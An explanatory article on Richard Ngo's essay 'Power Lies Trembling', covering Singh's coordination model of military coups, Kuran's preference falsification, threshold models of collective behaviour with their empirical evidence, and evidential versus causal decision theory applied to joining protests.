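# Richard Ngo's "Power Lies Trembling" and its use in thinking about AI politics

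## The review and the study of coups it begins with

*Power Lies Trembling* is an essay by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and philosopher, about how political power depends on what people expect one another to support. Ngo posted it to the online forum LessWrong on 22 February 2025, with a link to his blog, Mind the Future. It reviews three books, and its title takes a word from each: *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, on military coups; *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, on people who hide what they think; and *Fear and Trembling* (1843), by the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, on faith.

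Ngo grew up in New Zealand and Vietnam and studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, then machine learning at Cambridge. He told the physicist Steve Hsu that he worked as a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, left to do a year of a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning, and then became an in-house futurist at OpenAI. He now works independently.

The essay's argument has three steps. First, officers caught up in a coup back the side they expect to win, so expectations decide the result. Second, much of public opinion works the same way, because people fit what they say to what they think others will accept. Third, someone who wants to act well in such a situation needs something like faith, because he cannot first calculate what everyone else will do when they are trying to predict him too. The essay mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can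 do most of what the human mind can do, only once, in a list of large ideas that belief helps bring about. Ngo wrote about AI politics elsewhere.

### Coordination games and common knowledge

Suppose two friends lose each other in a large railway station, and both their phones are dead. They don't care where they meet, as long as they find each other. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each person does best by choosing what the others choose, so the outcome depends on what people expect each other to do. The friends might both go to the big clock in the main hall, without having agreed to, because each expects the other to think of it. The clock is then a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling.

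Now suppose someone announces over the loudspeakers that anyone who has lost a companion should go to the ticket office. Each friend hears it, knows that the other heard it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This makes the instruction common knowledge, so both friends know where to meet. A guard who whispered the same words to each friend separately would have helped much less, because neither could be sure that the other had heard them.

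Ngo thinks a coup can be modeled as a Keynesian beauty contest, in which each officer tries to pick the side that most other officers will pick. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. A shrewd entrant ignores her own taste and tries to guess what the others will guess that the others will guess, and the guessing can go many levels deep.

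### Three ways to picture a coup

Singh worked mainly on Ghana, which Ngo says had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983. He spent a year there and talked to people on both sides of the attempts. His publisher says he did 300 hours of interviews for *Seizing Power*. The book closely follows seven of the Ghanaian attempts, those between 1967 and 1981, according to *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review by the political scientist Kim Yi Dionne in Good Authority. It also includes a chapter on the Soviet Union in 1991 and a statistical study of coup attempts around the world.

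Singh treats a coup as a coordination game. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, for his own safety and his soldiers', and because a split in the army may lead to civil war. Singh offers this as an alternative to two familiar views. Some writers treat a coup as an election, in which officers join the plotters if they have had enough of the government, and the side with more support wins. Others, above all the strategist Edward Luttwak, treat it as a battle, which the plotters win through secrecy, speed and a well-aimed first strike. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh described officers who backed the side that was starting to win although they would have preferred the other. He said that officers fear a repeat of the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of a coup that neither side could finish.

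The three models lead to different expectations about what happens in a coup:

| | Coup as election | Coup as battle | Coup as coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unpopular ruler | Falls soon, because officers desert him | Lasts while his loyal units are stronger | Can last for years, while each officer expects the others to stay loyal |
| Parliaments and palaces | Matter little, since officers follow their grievances | Matter little unless they have military value | Matter a great deal, since holding them is a visible sign of strength |
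| The plotters' broadcast | Argues that the old government was bad | Directs rebel units and disrupts the government's communications | Announces that the coup has already won |

Dionne had once used the first column's reasoning herself, judging another coup in Lesotho unlikely because surveys showed that most citizens rejected military rule. Singh wrote a reply citing Mali as a counterexample, and Dionne conceded the point in Good Authority.

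Singh formalizes his model with a game called the battle of the sexes, as the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In this game the players prefer different outcomes, but each would rather make the same choice as the other than a different one. In an invented example, an officer who prefers the government gets 2 points if he and the rest of the army stay loyal, 1 point if he and they join the coup, and nothing if they end up on opposite sides. If the chance that the rest will join is *p*, joining is worth *p* to him and loyalty is worth 2(1 − *p*), so he should join once *p* passes two thirds.

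Now suppose he loses 10 points if the army splits, because he would be firing on fellow soldiers. The tipping point falls to 12/23, or about 52 percent. The more he dreads a divided army, the closer the tipping point gets to 50 percent and the less his own politics count. But if he values the government's survival at 50 points instead of 2, he should hold out until *p* passes about 85 percent. Mitchell Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that the theory works only if both factions care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and beliefs.

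### Making a fact

If expectations decide the result, plotters should try to make people believe that they have won. Singh calls this "making a fact", and it can work even if nobody believes the claim. Suppose a colonel hears on the radio that the whole army has joined the coup. He thinks this is a lie, but he suspects that the colonel in the next garrison may believe it, and he does not want to resist alone. The other colonel also thinks it is a lie and has the same worry about him. Both therefore join, which begins to make the announcement true.

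A meeting can have the same effect as a broadcast. As Ngo retells Singh, a few generals speak up confidently for a coup and then ask whether anyone objects. Nobody wants to object first, so everyone stays silent and takes the silence to mean that the coup has general support, even if most of them privately oppose it. An opponent will then find it very hard to rally them.

In 1978, nearly all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to be rid of the military ruler, Ignatius Acheampong, but they could not meet without him to discuss it, because the meeting itself would have given them away. Then Acheampong sent one general a letter criticizing the command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in Acheampong's own office. The election model does not easily explain the delay, since the commanders already wanted him gone but lacked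 a safe way to learn that the others would act. Because they shared that preference, the case shows how common knowledge can let people act on what they want, but not how expectations can override it.

In a more surprising case, Ngo says that Jerry Rawlings, a "low-level" soldier, carried out a successful coup with fewer than a dozen armed troops. Rawlings was a commissioned officer, a flight lieutenant in the air force, which is roughly equivalent to an army captain. Singh's lowest category runs from enlisted men up to captains, so the term fits. Rawlings took power twice, in June 1979 and on 31 December 1981. Ngo gives no date, but so small a force fits 1981 better, since in June 1979 mutinous soldiers had to free Rawlings from custody before he could lead anyone.

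Ngo is interested in how the government contributed to its own defeat. It broadcast warnings about Rawlings and pleaded with people not to help him. Every soldier who listened learned that the government was frightened and that every other soldier now knew it. A soldier who has heard rumors but has no idea how many others are involved is safest standing aside. Each one who does so makes the coup look stronger to the next. If this was the 1981 coup, though, Rawlings was also a former head of state with a large following in the ranks, and his popularity may have helped the coup succeed.

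The plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included most of the senior members of the Soviet government and had all the advantage in force, but they lost. Ngo writes that they struck while both the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the president of the Russian republic, Boris Yeltsin, were on vacation. Gorbachev was on vacation in Crimea, but Yeltsin had flown back from an official visit to Kazakhstan the evening before the coup and was at a dacha just outside Moscow. This matters because the plotters could easily have reached him there but failed to arrest him, and he was close enough to the Russian parliament to go there on the morning of the coup.

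Yeltsin made speeches against the coup from the parliament while his allies spread word that the plotters were losing support. As a result, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) writes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the assault on the parliament at the last moment. Orbach calls Yeltsin's campaign misinformation, which is only partly fair, because the head of the Soviet air force did oppose the coup and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. The plotters feared disobedience because of real defections as well as rumors, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved by itself.

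### What the evidence can bear

Stories like these can be cherry-picked, a possibility Ngo acknowledges in the Soviet case. Singh is also candid about a weakness in the interviews behind them. He told Democracy Paradox that former plotters would explain very convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader had turned undemocratic, and he would then find that they had begun plotting years earlier. He spent six hours with one man and interviewed people who knew him, but still could not tell what the man's motives had been. The same caution ought to apply to officers who say they switched sides to spare the country bloodshed, since that reason is flattering and easy to give afterwards.

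Singh's statistics, which do not depend on anyone's memory, cover 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which (238) succeeded. Sutton points out that only two correlations support the statistical case for coordination. Attempts succeed more often when the plotters hold higher rank and when earlier coups in the same country succeeded.

A later dataset gives figures for the first of these. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counted 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and sorted them by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, and everyone else, whom the study calls combat officers, succeeded in 29 percent. These rates imply about 146 successes in 191 attempts by elite officers and 83 in 286 by combat officers.

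Singh would explain the gap by what he calls soft power. Generals can call meetings, and people believe them when they say the army is united. Sutton's simpler explanation is that higher rank brings more guns. The gap is compatible with both, but the majors and colonels who command the fighting units are mostly in the less successful group, which counts against Sutton's explanation. Albrecht and colleagues also classify officers by political position, so Gamal Abdel Nasser counts as an elite officer in Egypt in 1954 although he was only a colonel. Position inside the regime therefore seems to matter apart from rank, which somewhat favors Singh. But insiders can also get close to the ruler. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, used data on coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to succeed. Someone who sees coups as battles would expect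 this, but so would Singh, because a captured leader cannot broadcast.

The link with past coups is weaker still. Singh argues that officers who remember a successful coup expect the next one to succeed too, and so help it along. In The Strategy Bridge, Rabinowitz doubts that memory works so mechanically, because officers can blame an earlier failure on incompetent plotters and still listen to a respected new leader. Burkina Faso shows how hard the causes are to separate. It had two successful coups in 2022, eight months apart. The first may well have made the second look feasible, but both groups of plotters also complained that the government was losing to jihadist insurgents, a grievance that had persisted between the coups.

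Historians and area specialists have objected mostly to the choice of cases. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight close studies come from one country, and that a dataset starting in 1950 leaves out Germany and Japan, where he thinks ideology decided the outcome. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, many officers at first believed the conspirators' assurance that the whole army was with them, but this support collapsed once the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel junior officers had some chance of winning over the undecided generals until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt.

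These cases are evidence against the claim, which Orbach attributes to Singh, that ideology does not matter in a coup. They are weaker evidence against the coordination model, because ideology shaped what people expected of one another. German officers abandoned the plot because they thought other soldiers would not follow it while Hitler lived, and every Japanese officer knew from the emperor's command what the rest would now do. Singh tells a similar story about Spain in 1981. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, he credits King Juan Carlos with defeating a coup by going on television in his military uniform to oppose it.

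Singh holds that a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the message and left senior officers unsure what was happening. The Strategy Bridge draws the opposite lesson, since the attempt ended when loyal mid-level officers confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz also questions Singh's use of Acheampong's 1975 "self-coup", in which a sitting ruler purged his own officers. Few scholars would call that a coup, and neither rival model was meant to explain it.

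In July 2016, rebel soldiers in Turkey took over the state broadcaster and announced that they were in control, much as Singh's account implies they should, but they still lost. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country by phone on CNN Türk, which the plotters had not yet shut down, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In On the Media, Singh attributed the failure to a poor broadcast. A newscaster read out an anonymous statement, whereas a general who shows his face gives viewers a reason to think he expects to win.

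That is plausible, but if a successful broadcast is taken to show that messages matter, and a failed one only that the message was bad, no coup could count against the theory. To avoid this, someone would have to judge the quality of the broadcast before knowing the result. Ngo makes a related complaint that Singh makes few advance predictions. He does not think Singh has refuted the other two models, and suggests that all three describe forces at work in the same events. For example, if the Soviet plotters had caught Yeltsin in their first strike, he could not have gone on to win the contest over expectations. Luttwak takes a similar position. In the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, his handbook on the subject, he describes a coup as politics with guns "as an aid to persuasion", and adds that coups rarely succeed if the guns are used much.

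### Will radio still matter?

Ngo adds a prediction of his own, that radio will stay important for coups in developing countries even where most people no longer get their news from it. The internet carries far more information, but radio has a small, fixed number of channels, so a listener can assume that everyone else has heard the same thing.

Singh had made much the same case about Twitter during Venezuela's failed 2019 uprising, in an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019). A commander who sees a tweet from the opposition leader Juan Guaidó cannot tell how many other officers have seen it. Probably few have, because following Guaidó's account would mark a soldier as a traitor. Even a viral tweet spreads too slowly for an event that is over in hours. Luttwak disagrees, and in the revised *Coup d’État* he warns plotters that they can no longer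 gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even very small countries may now have a dozen and all broadcasting is losing ground to social media.

This can be checked against many later coups. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven in Africa between 2020 and 2025. *Much Ado About Coups with Naunihal Singh* (McBrien, Singh and Patja, 2023) describes how soldiers in Gabon seized communication channels and government buildings in the capital in August 2023. In Gabon, Burkina Faso and Niger, uniformed officers announced the takeover on television surrounded by comrades, which is close to what Singh says the Turkish plotters should have done.

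So plotters still go to the broadcasters. Because the medium was television, this supports the broader idea behind Ngo's prediction more than the prediction itself. It also leaves open whether the announcements won anyone over or merely reported a coup that had already succeeded. Yekple and Mitkov add that citizens in the streets often supported these coups, so the election model may explain part of what happened too. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a widely used list of coups, added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. Testing the prediction there would mean asking officers what Singh asked in Ghana, and also what they heard in the first few hours and on which channel.

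## Threshold models of public opinion and the evidence for them

Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* that ordinary people hide their preferences for years, much as Singh's officers hide their loyalties during the few hours of a coup. He distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express if nobody could punish or reward her for it, from her public preference, the one she shows others. He calls it preference falsification when social pressure makes her show a preference she does not hold. Someone who dislikes the government is censoring herself if she stays at home and says nothing, but she is falsifying her preference if she applauds at its rallies.

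People resent having to pretend. Honesty can hurt them too, by an amount that depends on how many people are on each side, since those people do the rewarding and punishing. In an invented example, pretending to support the government harms a woman by 7 points, through lost self-respect. Open dissent would harm her by 10 points if nobody else dissented, and by 10(1 − *x*) if a share *x* of the population already did. She therefore speaks up once *x* passes 30 percent, which is her threshold. If she comes to hate the government more, so that pretending harms her by 8 points, her threshold falls to 20 percent. But if only 5 percent of people are dissenting, she goes on applauding and nobody can see that anything has changed.

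An unpopular arrangement can therefore last for years and then fall quickly. Discontent lowers people's thresholds without changing what anyone does, until a small event prompts enough people to dissent that the next most willing join them. Each person who speaks up makes it safer for the next, and the result is a preference cascade.

Kuran's best-known case is communist Eastern Europe, where citizens proved their loyalty by denouncing dissidents they privately admired, which made speaking out more dangerous for everyone else. In 1989, several of these governments fell within months of one another. Hidden opposition was one cause, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the governments, which made protesting less dangerous for everyone at once.

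The Indian caste system shows how hidden opposition may disappear over a longer period. People who objected to caste risked being shunned, so they kept quiet, and their children grew up without hearing their objections. According to *Private Truths and Public Lies*, Living Economics' summary of the book, someone who has never heard that caste violates equality may never think of it. Eventually most support for the system is sincere, and little hidden opposition remains. An outsider would find it hard to tell this situation from the Eastern European one.

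### How the threshold model works

The model behind this account is older than Kuran's book. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting.

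If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

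For larger groups it is easier to draw a graph. Let *r* be the share of people acting now, and *F*(*r*) the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. The share acting at the next step is *F*(*r*). Neyman (2021), in *Social behavior curves, equilibria, and radicalism*, calls the graph of *F* a social behavior curve, and Ngo borrows his example of people deciding whether to wear masks. When 35 percent of people are wearing masks, about 50 percent want to, so more people put them on, which persuades still more.

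It stops rising where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the share acting next equals the share acting now. At such a point everyone who wants to wear a mask is wearing one, and nobody else wants to start. Neyman's curve meets the diagonal at roughly 0, 25, 65, 90 and 96 percent, so the outcome depends on the starting point:

| Share wearing masks at the start | Where it ends up |
|---|---|
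| Below 25% | 0% |
| Between 25% and 90% | About 65% |
| Above 90% | About 96% |

The curve lies above the diagonal just to the left of 65 percent, so more people start wearing masks, and below it just to the right, so some people stop. A crossing from above to below is stable because mask wearing returns to that level after a small change. At 25 percent the curve crosses from below to above, which makes that point unstable. If 24 percent of people wear masks, the habit disappears, but if 26 percent do, it spreads to 65 percent.

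Suppose a good argument for masks lowers everyone's threshold by five percentage points, which moves the curve five points to the left. If the curve near a stable equilibrium is a straight line with slope *s*, the equilibrium rises by 5*s*/(1 − *s*) points. If the slope is zero, nobody has a threshold nearby and the equilibrium doesn't move. A slope of 3/8 gives a rise of 3 points, the same as in the case Neyman considers typical. A slope of 0.9 gives a rise of 45 points, because each new mask-wearer brings in nearly one more.

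Neyman also draws a case in which the curve dips only slightly below the diagonal. Lowering everyone's threshold by five points lifts that part of the curve above the diagonal, so the old equilibrium disappears and half the population changes its behavior before the curve meets the diagonal again. Raising everyone's threshold by five points afterwards does not reverse the change, because the higher equilibrium still exists and drops only slightly.

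Such a jump can happen even if the average threshold stays the same, so a pollster who knew only the average would have no warning. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and gradually increased the spread. The number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2.

Ngo treats a coup as an extreme case. Because officers want to be on the winning side, their thresholds cluster near 50 percent. The resulting curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and very steep in the middle. It has stable equilibria at the two ends, where almost everyone backs the same side, and an unstable one between them. A few extra points of support decide the outcome only when support is already near the middle. A false victory broadcast changes how much support officers think the coup has, without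 changing their thresholds.

### What the model leaves out

Ngo concedes four limits of threshold models. They allow only two options, although most people are noncommittal on most issues, and adding a third option can make opinion cycle without settling. They count a lukewarm supporter as much as a devoted one. They have no memory, so they treat a movement that has been growing for months like one that has just shrunk to the same size. They also leave out social networks, although people respond mainly to those around them.

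A fixed threshold curve cannot represent how attending one protest can change the way people behave the next time. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen students in Hong Kong an indirect incentive to attend a protest. Those who went because of it were more likely to protest again a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed.

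Granovetter had already begun to add social networks to his model in 1978. Suppose a man with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 people out of 100 rioting. If they are all strangers, he stays out. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom are rioting, and he counts each friend twice, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Friendships can also keep a riot from spreading. When Granovetter's team simulated the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 and added friendships, the most common result in most of the versions they tried was a single rioter.

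### Evidence that people hide their views

Kuran applies his theory to segregation in the United States, which he thinks outlasted white support for it because whites did not know that others had changed their minds too. He cites a study from the 1970s in which 18 percent of whites favored segregation but 47 percent believed that most whites did. This is good evidence that people misjudged one another's views, which sociologists call pluralistic ignorance, but it does not show that they were lying about their own. Whites may have been judging by old laws, loud neighbors or memories of their parents, and people who merely kept quiet could have left the same false impression. If some respondents hid segregationist views from the interviewer, more than 18 percent favored segregation, and the guesses about other whites were less mistaken than they look. The study also came after the civil rights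 laws of the 1960s, so it is only indirect evidence of what whites believed before them.

The claims about affirmative action are more contested. Kuran wrote in 1995 that white Americans were "overwhelmingly opposed to special privileges for blacks" but were afraid to say so in public because they might be called racists. Ngo adds that this fear made affirmative action increasingly entrenched until the recent rise of MAGA. But white Americans had been telling pollsters for years that they opposed racial preferences. California voters banned them in the state's public institutions in 1996, voters in Washington state and Michigan later did the same, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions. Affirmative action was hardly becoming steadily more entrenched, although Kuran could reply that he would expect hidden opposition to appear in a secret ballot.

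Supporters of affirmative action also reject the phrase "special privileges" and the suggestion that fear kept the policy going. William Bowen and Derek Bok, former presidents of Princeton and Harvard, argued in *The Shape of the River* (1998) that black students admitted to selective colleges under the policy had gone on to successful careers and civic leadership. A university president who believed this had a sincere reason to defend the policy.

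To detect falsification, researchers need to compare what people say openly with what they say when nobody can identify their answer. A list experiment provides the second kind of answer. Researchers show one random group a short list of, say, politicians, and ask how many each person supports, but not which ones. A second random group sees the same list with one more name. If the first group averages 1.2 and the second averages 2.0, about 80 percent of people support the added politician, although no individual has revealed whether they do.

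*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. The same team repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022 for *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), and this time the list estimates were 10 to 20 points below the opinion polls. But placebo lists suggested that the method itself produced estimates that were too low. The team concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though it warned at PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, that his true support was much less certain than it had seemed in 2015.

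Other surveys in Russia in 2020 and 2021 tested whether Putin's apparent popularity affects his support. Respondents prompted to think his ratings were low became less supportive, while prompting respondents to think they were high had no effect. The drop also appeared in a list experiment, so people seem to have changed their minds, not just what they said publicly. These results support Kuran's view that opinion depends on what others seem to think, but they suggest that this can happen without people hiding their views.

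Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) report a clearer case of concealment in *Protests as Strategic Games*. In 2016 they directly asked 790 students at a Hong Kong university sensitive political questions and used lists with another 786. When asked directly, 22 percent supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, but the lists implied about 39 percent. The two methods gave similar answers on independence for Hong Kong, views of the Chinese Communist Party and whether the students considered themselves Hong Kongese, though the samples were too small to detect a gap of much less than 10 points. The students seem to have hidden one especially dangerous opinion while stating others quite freely. Ngo summarizes Kuran as saying that conformity has a big effect on the beliefs people express on basically all political topics, which goes well beyond this finding.

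### Evidence that people follow one another

Cascades also require people to act because others do. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added people who always typed a different one.

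In the five groups where this committed minority was less than 25 percent of the group, an average of only 6 percent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five where it was between 25 and 31 percent, at least 72 percent of the others switched. Two groups with these opposite outcomes differed by only one committed person.

This is strong evidence that tipping points can exist, but it is not evidence for preference falsification, because nobody had a private attachment to either name. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent figure is not universal, and in their model it varies with how many past rounds people remember. In 2025, team member Andrea Baronchelli and two other researchers ran a similar naming game with groups of AI language models. Committed minorities overturned conventions there too, but the size they needed varied widely between models.

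Real protests can work the other way. A week before Hong Kong's annual democracy march on 1 July 2016, Cantoni and colleagues also asked 1,234 students whether they planned to go and what share of the others they thought did. The day before the march, they told a random two thirds of the students the true figure, 17 percent. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone.

Students who had guessed too low now expected a bigger turnout, and their own attendance fell by 2.1 percentage points compared with similar students who had not heard the figure. Those who had guessed too high now expected a smaller turnout, and their attendance rose by 6.4 points. Both groups were therefore more willing to march when they expected fewer others to, which is the opposite of what a threshold model predicts. However, only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, and the published rates imply that the larger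 effect comes from 18 marchers among 248 informed students, against 1 among 113 uninformed ones.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. A student may feel free to stay home if enough others are going, or may fear that a large crowd will provoke a crackdown. Marching in a small protest also shows more commitment. Granovetter had described a similar case, a cautious person who joins a riot once 50 percent of people have joined but leaves at 90 percent, for fear of reprisals. If most people react like the Hong Kong students, the social behavior curve slopes downward, meets the diagonal only once, and cannot produce a cascade. Some newer network models therefore combine people who copy the majority around them with people who do the opposite.

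This does not refute Ngo's account of coups. Cantoni and colleagues think their result depends on a long-running movement and a government that tolerated protest. They think people may well follow the crowd in a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or crush his opponents. A researcher therefore has to find out which kind of situation people are in before drawing the curve.

### Predicting a surprise

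Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires*, published in April 1989, argued that support for a government that looks unshakeable may crumble after a slight rise in the apparent size of the opposition. The Berlin Wall fell that November, and this became the theory's most famous success. The theory could not have predicted the date, and Kuran holds that no theory can reliably predict the timing of revolutions while people hide their preferences. He predicts only that there will be more surprises, and says that accurate forecasts of revolutions, including their timing, would prove him wrong.

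That is a weak test, because revolutions might be unpredictable for other reasons. Granovetter showed that chance is enough to make them so, even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 percent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 percent will have one person who starts but nobody ready to follow. Around half the crowds will produce no riot or a single rioter, while in other crowds from the same city everyone may riot.

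The theory can also be applied too freely. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran listed Brexit and the election of Donald Trump as surprises of the same kind as the Iranian Revolution. When the American Association for Public Opinion Research investigated the 2016 election polls, it found that many voters had decided late and that many state polls had included too many college graduates. It found little evidence that Trump supporters had lied about their choice. Neyman admits a similar problem with his own suggestion that large revolutions rarely fizzle out. If one did, he could say it had never been large enough, and he does not know how to state the suggestion to rule out that excuse.

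Threshold models predict better when researchers can measure or set the thresholds in advance. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler did this in the laboratory for *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. The benefits of abandoning a norm grew gradually, but anyone who broke with it alone was penalized. In 96 percent of cases, their model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm. However, the experimenters knew the payoffs, and nobody knows them in a real dictatorship.

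Granovetter reports an attempt to estimate thresholds outside the laboratory. David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. The model predicted far better than standard methods when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Some of those characteristics could not have been measured beforehand, so even the good results call for caution.

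Real crowds may be somewhat easier to predict than Granovetter's imaginary one. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes cascades less sensitive to small differences between groups. In the crowd where the riot stopped at one person, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might break a window on a whim, and everyone else would then join in.

Forecasters would still need to know the thresholds. Neyman considers asking people what they would do if their neighbors acted first, but doubts that people know themselves well enough to answer. The Hong Kong students' answers give his doubt some support, since 17 percent said a week before the march that they would go or probably would, but only 3 percent went.

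## Decision theory, faith and the choice to act first

Forecasting a crowd is even harder for someone deciding whether to join it. A threshold model describes the crowd from outside, as a curve that a forecaster could in principle measure. Ngo thinks a member of the crowd cannot use the curve this way, writing, "You're not just intervening on the curve, you are the curve." Other people decide partly by predicting what she and people like her will do, and she keeps revealing how she is thinking, so her choice is correlated with theirs. If she tries to estimate the turnout before deciding, she has to predict people who are reasoning as she is, and she does not yet know what that reasoning will lead her to do.

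Ngo concludes that causal decision theory, on which one should choose an act for what it would cause, is misleading in social life. He would replace it with either evidential or functional decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under functional decision theory, one should choose as if setting the output of a decision procedure that others may share or predict.

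### The case for counting correlations

Philosophers usually compare these theories using Newcomb's problem. A being that has predicted hundreds of people's choices without a mistake offers a woman two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the being predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box and taking both gets her an extra $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because everyone who has done so has received $1 million. A functional decision theorist does the same, because the being's prediction depends on the procedure she is using to choose.

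The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that two prisoners can face the same problem without any predictor. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a philosophy paper about voting, gives his version in dollars. Each prisoner gains $1,000 by betraying the other and $1 million if the other stays silent. A causal decision theorist betrays. But if the two think alike, one prisoner's silence is evidence that the other will stay silent too. An evidential decision theorist stays silent if the chance that they choose alike is above 50.05 percent.

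Ngo's example is someone at home deciding whether to join an uprising against a hated ruler. In an invented version with numbers, joining a protest is worth 10 points to her if it succeeds and −20 if it fails, and staying home is worth 0. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), so she should join if *p* is above two thirds. At 50 percent, joining is worth −5. Now suppose her joining is evidence that people like her are joining all over the city, and that the chance of success, given that she joins, is 70 percent. An evidential decision theorist uses the 70 percent figure, which makes joining worth 7 − 6 = 1, so she joins. A causal decision theorist knows that one more marcher changes almost nothing, so she still uses 50 percent and stays home.

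The example favors Ngo's argument because it makes staying home worth nothing. Suppose instead that the ruler's fall is worth 10 points to her even if she stays home, and that she started out equally likely to go or stay. If the ruler's overall chance of falling is 50 percent, and 70 percent if she goes, it must be 30 percent if she stays. Staying home is then worth 3 points, compared with 1 point for joining. Without the correlation, staying home would have been better by 10 points instead of 2, so the correlation greatly reduces the temptation to let others take the risk but does not remove it.

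### How strong is the correlation?

Her joining raises the chance of success from 50 percent to more than two thirds only if she is more than twice as likely to join a protest that succeeds as one that fails. This can be true even if she knows of nothing that sets her apart from other residents. If 10 percent of the city turns out for a successful protest and 4 percent for a failed one, a typical resident who joins can raise her estimate to about 71 percent.

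But suppose she has marched in nearly every protest for years, and has a 90 percent chance of joining one that succeeds and an 85 percent chance of joining one that fails. Her joining raises the estimate only to about 51 percent. The more reliably someone acts, the less she can learn about others from her own action. This is awkward for Ngo, because the person he ends up admiring most would march whatever the odds. Her example may still inspire people who know about it, through ordinary causal influence.

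Knowing her own feelings can also break the correlation. If she notices before deciding that she is furious, and fury is what she has in common with the other marchers, then her decision to march gives her no further evidence about them. Philosophers call this the tickle defense of evidential decision theory, because it implies that a reflective evidential decision theorist will make the same choices as a causal one. Some models of deliberation seemed to show that the defense fails, but Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it works for some ways of deliberating. Even if it works, she may still have reason to march. If noticing her fury is enough to raise her estimate of the chance of success to 70 percent, a causal decision theorist should join too, because causal decision theory only rules out counting the act itself as evidence.

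In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a voter has usually seen how many people like her voted in the past, so her own vote gives her little new evidence about what they will do. He thinks evidential decision theory therefore gives much less weight to voting than logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory. A functional decision theorist asks what would happen if everyone who reasons as she does made the same choice, and she can ask this no matter how much she has already observed.

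It is hard for her to know how many such people there are. If a protest needs 10,000 people and 7,000 will come anyway, a group of 5,000 who think alike can decide the outcome, but a group of 50 cannot. Yudkowsky concedes that no two people reason in exactly the same way and that nobody has settled how to treat people who reason in nearly the same way. He adds that people who vote because of logical decision theory may be too few to matter.

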